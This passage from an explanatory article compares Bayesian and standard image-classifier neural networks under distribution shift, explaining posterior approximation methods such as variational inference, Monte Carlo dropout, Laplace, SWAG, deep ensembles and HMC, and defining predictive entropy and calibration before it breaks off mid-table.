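# Bayesian and standard neural networks under distribution shift: predictive entropy and calibration on altered and unfamiliar images

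## The two kinds of network and the data they are tested on

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through a long series of simple arithmetic steps using many adjustable numbers called weights. A standard network uses the single set of weights it has at the end of training. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over sets of weights and averages the predictions they give.

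Supporters of the Bayesian approach expect it to give more accurate predictions and probabilities that spread out when a picture differs from the training data. Researchers test the second expectation by training on a small, familiar collection of images, then testing on images that differ from it. They may brighten, rotate or move the test images, or use images from another collection. Any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given is a distribution shift. Bayesian networks have not always done better under such shifts. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian networks beat standard ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs but did worse on most of the corrupted versions.

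### From pixels to probabilities

A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters a network as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

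$$p(y=k\mid x,w)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights, $f_k(x)$ the logit of class $k$ and $K$ the number of classes. The results are positive and add up to one, and the largest is the network's confidence in its answer.

A network of this kind must divide all of the probability among the listed classes, so it cannot assign any to "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential also turns modest gaps between logits into near certainty. If nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the tenth class gets 69% of the probability. It gets 94% if its logit is 5, and 99.7% if its logit is 8.

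Training only raises the probability the network gives to the correct label on each training image. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider giving such a network an image of an airplane. If the airplane shares a few of those features with cats or dogs, the network may label it as one of them with high confidence, even if it barely resembles either.

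Standard networks can be highly confident on images unlike those they were trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on pictures of printed letters. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 95% on the CIFAR-10 test set and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its possible answers was correct.

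Hein and colleagues also proved that part of the problem lies in the architecture. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an image $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gaps between the logits grow linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes share the same $v$ within a region.

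The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, which can't be scaled up without limit because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the permitted range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% on 99.9% of these images.

The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training points, instead drift towards equal class probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built class to a standard network prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the data.

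A network's confidence can be badly misleading as a probability and still separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network averaged 92% confidence on printed letters, but a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen letter about 85% of the time.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and average

The Bayesian treatment starts from the observation that many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well. Keeping only one setting loses information about how uncertain the choice was.

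The prior, $p(w)$, is a distribution over settings of the weights before any data come in. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, which makes small weights more probable than large ones. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the correct labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, multiplied together. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

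$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

A setting of the weights has high posterior density if it fits the labels and the prior does not give it very low density. The denominator in Bayes' rule only makes the distribution integrate to one.

Standard training fits into this picture as the search for the posterior's highest point, the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution:

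$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\left[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)\right]$$

With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$, the second term equals $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. This is the penalty on large weights that most practitioners already apply. The standard network then predicts using only $p(y\mid x,w_{\text{MAP}})$.

A Bayesian network uses every setting, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average:

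$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

This integral can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so in practice researchers draw $M$ settings of the weights, $w_1,\dots,w_M$, from the posterior, or from an approximation to it that takes less computation, and average the class probabilities they give, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p(y\mid x,w_i)$.

Ideally, the sampled networks make different predictions where the training data doesn't constrain them. All of them fit the training images, so their predictions on new images of the same kind should mostly agree, and the average should be as confident as each network's own prediction. On an unfamiliar image, one network may assign nearly all its probability to "truck" and another to "frog", so their average is uncertain even though each network is confident.

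In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled networks for CIFAR-10 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very computationally intensive method that approaches the exact posterior. For certain test photographs, some sampled networks gave the true label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that almost every sampled network may be overconfident even though their average prediction is not.

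However, Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the sampled networks will disagree on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty, Bayesian or not, is about which known label to choose, not whether an image belongs with the training data at all. In their thought experiment, a model receives unlimited training data, and its posterior shrinks until all the sampled networks are practically the same. Their disagreement then disappears on all images, even though there are as many unfamiliar images as before.

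The argument is sound, but it describes a limiting case. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained on 40,960 images, and the networks they sampled still differed considerably. Only tests can show how much those differences help at that scale.

### Altered images and unfamiliar classes

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, separate two sorts of test that papers often file together under "out-of-distribution".

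Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $p(x)$ differs between training and test, but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a brightened photograph of a ship still has the label "ship". Because every test image still belongs to one of the classes seen in training, testers can measure both the network's accuracy and its calibration. In a well-calibrated network, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence are correct.

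When an image belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on, no available answer is correct, so accuracy is meaningless. For example, a CIFAR-10 network shown a house number can assign it only to one of ten classes of animals and vehicles. Testers can examine only how the network distributes probability among its classes, which they usually summarize with predictive entropy. The entropy is 0 nats when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 nats when ten classes share it equally.

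The right level of entropy therefore depends on the image. A CIFAR-10 network should have high entropy on a house number but low entropy on a slightly brightened ship, provided that it still predicts "ship". Ovadia and colleagues want uncertainty to increase with the severity of an alteration because they assume that accuracy falls with it. If accuracy doesn't fall, rising entropy is a fault. Li and colleagues go further, arguing that designers build image networks so that harmless changes don't affect the prediction, which means that using the prediction to detect those changes works against the design.

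### The datasets

Seven collections supply most of the images.

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who describe it in *The MNIST Database*, scaled the digits to a common size and centred them, so a network trained on MNIST has met very little variation in position.
- Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 grey images of fashion products in ten categories. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, gave it the same image size and file format as MNIST, so an MNIST network accepts its pictures without any conversion.
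- notMNIST has the letters A to J, which its maker, the blogger yaroslavvb (2011), extracted from publicly available fonts.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing. As Krizhevsky lists them in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs in 100 narrower classes, among them leopards, oak trees and telephones.
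- STL-10 has colour photographs at 96 by 96 pixels. Stanford's page for it names CIFAR-10 as the inspiration, and nine of the ten classes are the same; STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs.
- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, has colour photographs of digits from house-number signs. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, and the version with single cropped digits has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images.

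Whether a dataset is unfamiliar depends on what the network was trained on, so a result on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, can only be interpreted if the training set is known. Ovadia and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, whose classes those networks had never seen, so no prediction could be correct. Izmailov and colleagues, in their paper on covariate shift, cropped the same photographs, turned them grey and tested MNIST networks on them. These networks had learned the same digits in a different style, so they were scored on accuracy. High entropy on SVHN is therefore the correct response from a CIFAR-10 network, but from an MNIST network it at best reflects the difficulty of the images.

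STL-10 also contains both familiar and unfamiliar classes. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues scored networks trained on CIFAR-10 on the nine classes the two datasets share and left out the monkeys, which have no CIFAR-10 label.

Unfamiliar classes also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is a hard example for a CIFAR-10 network because it looks much like both an automobile and a truck, but Krizhevsky's definitions exclude pickups from both classes. Hein and colleagues' standard MNIST network averaged 65% confidence on Fashion-MNIST but 82% on handwritten letters, which look more like digits.

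### One picture through the whole test

In this example, we train on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and draw three networks from the posterior, though real studies draw many more. We give each network a photograph of a ship from the test set, first unaltered and then heavily brightened. To test the networks on unfamiliar classes, we replace the ship with a house number from SVHN. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

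| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, unaltered | ship 98%, airplane 2% | ship 97%, airplane 3% | ship 96%, airplane 4% | ship 97%, airplane 3% | 0.13 |
| Ship, brightened | ship 90%, airplane 10% | ship 60%, airplane 40% | ship 30%, airplane 70% | ship 60%, airplane 40% | 0.67 |
| House number | truck 94%, ship 3%, cat 3% | ship 94%, truck 3%, cat 3% | cat 94%, truck 3%, ship 3% | truck, ship and cat 33% each | 1.10 |

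A standard network would correspond roughly to one of the middle columns. On the house number, each network alone has an entropy of 0.27, and the average reaches 1.10 only because the three chose different labels. If all three had put 94% on "truck", the average would also have been 94% truck, with an entropy of 0.27, and the extra computation would have made no difference.

The tester repeats this for thousands of pictures and compares the results with those for the unaltered test set. For the brightened ships, the tester compares both entropies and error rates, and for the house numbers, how far the entropies lie above those of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. This comparison is essential because a network that gave 10% to every class on every picture would have the maximum entropy of 2.30 on every house number and every ship.

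## How each method turns trained weights into predictions

The denominator in Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. With two weights, a computer could approximate it by working out the fit at each point on a 100 by 100 grid and adding up the 10,000 results. With a million weights, trying only two values for each would mean $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The integral has no formula either, because a network's outputs depend on its weights in too complicated a way. The Bayesian model average is another integral over the same space, so it has the same problem.

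For any setting of the weights, however, a computer can easily calculate the numerator, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$, and its gradient, which gives the direction in which the numerator rises fastest. Every method below starts from these calculations. The methods differ in how many weight settings they use and how they choose them.

### The standard network

Training starts from random weights. The program uses each small batch of images to calculate the gradient of the log posterior, then moves all the weights a small step uphill. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("descent" because programmers usually flip the sign and minimise a loss). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. At the end the program saves the final weights. To classify an image, it runs the image through the layers once, in a forward pass.

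Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that this is not Bayesian inference, even though the training objective includes a prior.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution $q(w)$ to it as closely as the form of $q$ allows. In the mean-field version, $q$ gives each weight an independent normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Blundell et al. (2015) trained networks this way in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*.

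The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the average of $\log q(w)-\log p(w)$ over weights drawn from $q$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the posterior itself, but substituting Bayes' rule for it gives

$$\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\big)=\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]+\log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

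The intractable part, $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, does not depend on $q$, so training can ignore it and minimise the rest:

$$\mathcal{F}(q)=\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big].$$

Many papers maximise $-\mathcal{F}$ instead and call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The KL term penalises bell curves that differ from the prior. If the prior for a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $q$ has mean 1, the KL divergence is 2.31 nats for a narrow curve with $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.82 nats for a wider one with $\sigma=0.5$. The likelihood term rewards narrow curves for weights that strongly affect how well the network fits the training labels, so these weights stay close to particular values, while weights that don't affect the fit return to the prior.

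In each training step, the program draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight, sets $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, computes the gradient at $w$ as usual and uses it to update both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights from the trained distribution $q$, runs the image through the network with each set and averages the resulting probabilities.

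However, $q$ may approximate the posterior poorly. Treating the weights as independent ignores how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. A single bell-shaped distribution can also miss other good solutions. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues plotted a slice of a CIFAR-10 posterior through three of their samples, the samples lay on three apparently separate peaks.

Variational training was also slow and hard to tune on large networks for years. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) made it work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, by borrowing techniques from standard training. Their method took 76 seconds per epoch and reached 67.4% accuracy, while SGD took 44 seconds and reached 67.8%. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade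 and colleagues, 2026) reports that IVON, a variational optimiser, now matches the accuracy of AdamW, a standard optimiser, with nearly the same computing resources for training.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units in a network to zero each time it processes an image, so that the network does not rely too much on any one unit. Programmers normally switch dropout off for predictions and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, propose leaving it on. The program runs the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units set to zero each time, and averages the probabilities. This works on any network that already uses dropout, and the only extra computation is the repeated forward passes, which can run in parallel.

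To justify the method, Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. The approximating distribution $q$ is over networks with random units removed.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the user does not tune the dropout rate on the training data, because any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data. The trained weights do depend on the data, which partly answers the objection. But the rate alone determines how much each weight varies relative to its size, so ten times as many training images would leave that relative variation unchanged, whereas a true posterior would generally narrow.

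### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation begins with a finished standard network. The log posterior has a peak at $w_{\text{MAP}}$, where its slope is zero, so close to the peak its curvature largely determines its shape:

$$\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\log p(w_{\text{MAP}}\mid\mathcal{D})-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w_{\text{MAP}})^{\top}H\,(w-w_{\text{MAP}}).$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the posterior's peak. Up to a constant, the right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $\Sigma=H^{-1}$, which is used to approximate the posterior.

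For a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so storing it in full is impractical. A diagonal version keeps one number per weight. A Kronecker-factored version keeps one block per layer, built from two much smaller matrices. Most implementations also use the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation, which replaces the network's second derivatives with products of first derivatives.

Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the original network with them often gives poor predictions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) show why in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, using a model with two weights, small enough for the Gaussian to be compared with 100,000 HMC samples. The true posterior is lopsided, but the Gaussian is symmetric and extends into regions where the true posterior has almost no probability. Some weights drawn from those regions give very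 inaccurate predictions, which distort the average.

They propose replacing the network, for prediction only, with its straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,w_{\text{MAP}})+J(x)\,(w-w_{\text{MAP}}).$$

$J(x)$ measures how much each logit changes when each weight changes slightly. Immer and colleagues argue that the Gauss–Newton approximation already treats the network as linear in its weights, so predictions should use the same linear model. In the two-weight example, the linearised predictions closely resembled those of HMC. Across several standard classification datasets, they were much better than the original network's predictions when both used the same Gaussian.

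Linearisation also makes sampling faster. If the weights follow a Gaussian, the linearised logits do too, with mean $f(x,w_{\text{MAP}})$ and covariance $J\Sigma J^{\top}$. For CIFAR-10 this covariance is a 10 by 10 matrix, so drawing thousands of logit vectors and averaging their softmax probabilities takes almost no time. Most of the computation goes into $J(x)$, which requires the derivatives of all ten logits with respect to the weights for every new image.

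### SWAG

SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian, also fits a Gaussian, but it measures the spread from the path that SGD takes. Maddox and colleagues start from a trained network and continue training with a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around among good solutions instead of settling. The program records the weights at regular intervals, usually once per epoch, and updates three things:

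- a running average of the weights, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$, which becomes the centre of the Gaussian;
- a running average of their squares, which gives each weight its own variance, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$;
- the last $K$ deviations from the running average, stored as the columns of a matrix $\hat{D}$, which record how weights move together.

A new set of weights is then

$$\tilde{\theta}=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat{D}z_2,$$

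where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random draws from standard bell curves. As with mean-field inference, the program draws many sets and averages their predictions. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using statistics from the training images, also need fresh statistics for every set of weights.

The theory that first connected SGD's path to the posterior relies on assumptions that Maddox and colleagues found do not hold in deep networks, so they defend SWAG with empirical evidence instead. When they plotted the posterior of a large CIFAR-100 network along the directions in which SGD had moved, it was roughly Gaussian around the solution, and SWAG's approximation matched its shape well. This evidence covers only the region of the posterior that SGD had already found.

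### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several standard networks, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of training images. For a new image, they average the networks' predicted probabilities with equal weight. They can also train each network on slightly altered images designed to increase its loss.

Deep ensembles train every network on the full training set. An older method trains each network on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and this gave worse results in the original deep ensemble experiments. Since the networks share the same data, their disagreement comes only from randomness in training, and the training objective does not reward it.

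The computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to the number of networks. Even so, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers widely regard ensembles as the best approach in practice for models too large for variational inference or sampling methods such as HMC.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, does not assume any shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape whose height is $U(w)=-\log[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)]$. Low ground corresponds to high posterior density. Each iteration has three steps:

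1. The sampler gives the particle a random push by drawing a momentum $m$ from a bell curve.
2. It simulates the particle's movement in many tiny "leapfrog" steps, each of which requires the gradient over the entire training set.
3. It compares the total energy, $U(w)+\lVert m\rVert^2/2$, at the start and the end. Real motion would conserve this energy, so any change is a simulation error. If the energy has risen by $\Delta$, the sampler accepts the new position with probability $e^{-\Delta}$ and otherwise stays where it was. If it has not risen, the sampler always accepts.

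Sampling does not require the denominator of Bayes' rule, because it only adds the same constant to the log posterior at every setting of the weights. Over a long enough run, the sampler visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

Izmailov and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10 to learn what an accurate posterior looks like, not to propose a practical tool. They ran a 20-layer network on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the data would divide evenly among the chips. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function and batch normalisation with a layer that processes each image separately.

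Each simulated path had length $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. Larger steps would have required less computation but been less accurate. In a separate test, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at this step size to 12.5% at a step size 50 times as large.

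The run used three separate chains of samples, each from a different random start. The first 50 samples of each chain were discarded and the next 240 kept, for a total of 720. Counting the discarded samples, the run took 870 paths of 70,248 steps. Every step processes the whole training set, so the run used as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of SGD.

Even this run may not have sampled the posterior perfectly. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. The ratio was below 1.1, which indicates close agreement, for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images. Some individual weights had very large ratios, so the chains were exploring different parts of weight space. But the predictions matter more here than the weights, so the run is a good reference for what exact Bayesian averaging would predict.

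Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a related method that needs less computation, uses small batches and adds random noise to each step. Izmailov and colleagues used it to collect 900 samples in 10,000 epochs. The samples are biased because SGLD has no acceptance step and the small batches add more noise.

### Predictions without repeated passes

Variational training now takes about as much compute as standard training, so the main extra computation is the many forward passes at prediction time. Wieczorek and colleagues avoid these repeated passes by sending a mean and a variance through the network instead of a single number. If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25 and its input is exactly 3, the product has mean 6 and variance 2.25. Similar rules cover the other layers. The last step draws random logits from the resulting Gaussian, which takes very little compute.

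One such pass takes two to three times as long as an ordinary forward pass. On CIFAR-10, with a small transformer, it reached 80.3% accuracy, while averaging over four sampled sets of weights reached 79.3% and took almost twice as long. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was also smaller, 0.9 percentage points compared with 1.2 for the four-sample average. The rules assume that activations are independent, so the method needs a small set of held-out images to correct the variances. Streamlining, an earlier method from 2025, used simpler rules that left the means unchanged until the final layer. It was no better than a single pass with the mean weights at choosing which images to leave unclassified. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only posteriors from IVON and left out-of-distribution detection to future work.

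The table gives the resource requirements for a hypothetical network of one million weights, calculated with 30 samples for methods that let the user choose the number, an ensemble of five and $K=20$ for SWAG.

| Method | Training | Numbers stored | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | one run | 1 million | 1 pass |
| Mean-field variational inference | one run, sometimes slower | 2 million | 30 passes |
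| Monte Carlo dropout | one run | 1 million | 30 passes |
| Laplace, diagonal and linearised | one run, then the curvature over the training set | 2 million | 1 pass plus derivatives of every logit |
| SWAG | one run plus extra epochs | 22 million | 30 passes |
| Deep ensemble | five runs | 5 million | 5 passes |
| HMC, as in the 2021 experiment | over 60 million epochs | 720 million | 720 passes |
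| Variance propagation | one variational run, then a short correction | 2 million | 1 pass at two to three times the usual cost |

### Posterior temperature and data augmentation

Many Bayesian experiments do not sample from the posterior itself but from a sharper or flatter version of it:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\big(p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, and $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior. Posteriors with $T$ below 1 are called "cold". If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at $T=1$, it is 1,024 times as probable at $T=0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the most probable setting, and the Bayesian network becomes a standard one.

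In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues argued that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors ($T<1$), and that at $T=1$ they do worse than a single network trained with SGD. If true, this would be a serious problem for the Bayesian approach, since Bayes' rule permits only $T=1$. If cold posteriors do better, that suggests the prior, the likelihood or the sampling is wrong.

Izmailov and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from Wenzel and colleagues. Their HMC samples at $T=1$ beat both SGD and an ensemble of 50 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. On the IMDB film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy of any temperature they tried. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and found that the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. However, they also found that lower temperatures made HMC more robust to noisy images.

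Data augmentation means training on random crops and mirror images of the training pictures. It usually improves accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. The likelihood treats every labelled image as an independent observation. A mirrored image is not independent because its label is copied from the original, so counting every version as a new image exaggerates the evidence. Averaging the log probabilities of the versions and counting them as one image gives an expression that does not correspond to any proper likelihood. Random crops would also change the distribution HMC was sampling from while it ran, so Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation out.

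Osawa and colleagues corrected for data augmentation by counting each CIFAR-10 image as ten. They counted random crops of the padded image as five different images (the four corners and the centre), then doubled that for mirroring. This multiplies the log-likelihood by ten, which is equivalent to setting a temperature of 0.1 on the likelihood while leaving the prior unchanged.

On this evidence, the ordinary posterior works well for networks trained without data augmentation. For networks trained with augmentation, Bayes' rule does not determine how much evidence a cropped copy of an image provides, so a temperature below 1 may be a reasonable correction.

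### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is the true one and spreads probability over others only because the data has not yet identified it. As data accumulates, the average narrows to that setting. An ensemble keeps combining different networks however much data there is, which can help if no single network is right.

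Others regard an ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes it as replacing the posterior with spikes of equal size at several of its peaks. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than mean-field methods did, so the supposedly non-Bayesian method was the better approximation. But an ensemble doesn't account for the width of each peak. If one network lands on a broad peak and another on a narrow one, the ensemble weights them equally, even though the broad peak can hold far more posterior probability.

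Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive both approaches from a single optimisation problem. It looks for the distribution $Q$ over weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(w)\,dQ(w)+\lambda\,D(Q,P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution and $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\lambda=1$, the answer is the Bayesian posterior with prior $P$. Without the second term, many different distributions are equally good answers, and where the ensemble's networks end up depends on where they started. On this account, the missing piece is the pull towards a prior.

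In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) claim that deep ensembles are exactly Bayesian. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior using the data, here by maximising the average likelihood of the training labels under the prior. This average cannot exceed the maximum likelihood, so the best possible prior puts all of its probability on weights that reach that maximum. Those weights all fit the labels equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum is one such prior, and averaging its members' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

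The proof is correct under its assumptions, which include a completely unrestricted prior. But it also applies to an "ensemble" of one, so a standard network at the maximum likelihood would also be Bayesian, and the term would no longer distinguish the two kinds of network. Blundell and colleagues also note that statisticians disagree about whether the prior may be chosen from the data. Deep ensembles are not Bayesian if a Bayesian method must use a prior that does not depend on the data and weight networks by their posterior probability.

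### Which methods papers call Bayesian

Software libraries and surveys often treat ensembles as a separate category. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) list variational networks, SWAG and SGLD as Bayesian, and put Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation among "post-hoc" methods, which add uncertainty estimates to trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead count Monte Carlo dropout as an approximate Bayesian method, and use it as a main comparison for their ensembles. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes SWAG as approximate Bayesian inference. Izmailov and colleagues use "Bayesian network" to mean one with weights sampled by HMC.

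These differences explain some apparent contradictions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues write that ensembles usually outperform Bayesian networks, while Izmailov and colleagues report that Bayesian networks outperform even large ensembles on ordinary test images. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC, whereas most comparisons use approximations that need little computation.

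## Predictive entropy and calibration: definitions, formulas and limits

Bayesian and standard networks both output a single list of class probabilities for each image. Researchers condense the thousands of lists from a test set into a few scores. Some scores require the correct labels, but others, including entropy, depend only on the probabilities, so a badly trained network that is unsure about everything can do well on them.

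### Entropy and its two parts

If the averaged probabilities for an image are $p_1,\dots,p_K$, their predictive entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,$$

where a class with probability 0 adds nothing. The maximum, $\ln K$, is 2.30 nats for ten classes but 4.61 for a hundred. An entropy of 2 therefore means near-total uncertainty for a CIFAR-10 network and much less for a CIFAR-100 network.

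Entropy depends on all the predicted probabilities, whereas confidence is only the largest one. Suppose one prediction gives two classes 50% each, and another gives one class 50% and splits the rest evenly among nine others. Both have 50% confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.79.

When the list is an average over $M$ sampled networks, part of its entropy comes from the individual networks and part from their disagreement:

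$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(i)}\big)}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Here $p^{(i)}$ is the list from network $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all $M$ lists. The average entropy is the uncertainty about the label that would remain, on average, if we knew which sampled network to use. The mutual information is the uncertainty that this knowledge would remove. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that mutual information is never negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality because entropy is concave, so the entropy of the average list is at least as large as the average entropy of the lists. A standard network produces only one list, so its mutual information is always zero.

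Suppose two sampled networks each give 0.91 to one of ten classes and 0.01 to each of the other nine. Each distribution has an entropy of $0.91\times0.094+9\times0.01\times4.605=0.50$ nats. If the networks favour the same class, their average is the same distribution, so the predictive entropy is also 0.50. If they favour different classes, the average gives 0.46 to two classes and 0.01 to the other eight, and its entropy is $2\times0.46\times0.777+8\times0.01\times4.605=1.08$. The average entropy is still 0.50, so the remaining 0.58 is mutual information.

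An entropy of 1.08 doesn't always mean disagreement. Both networks might be torn between the same two classes:

| Network A | Network B | Average entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0.91 | cat 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
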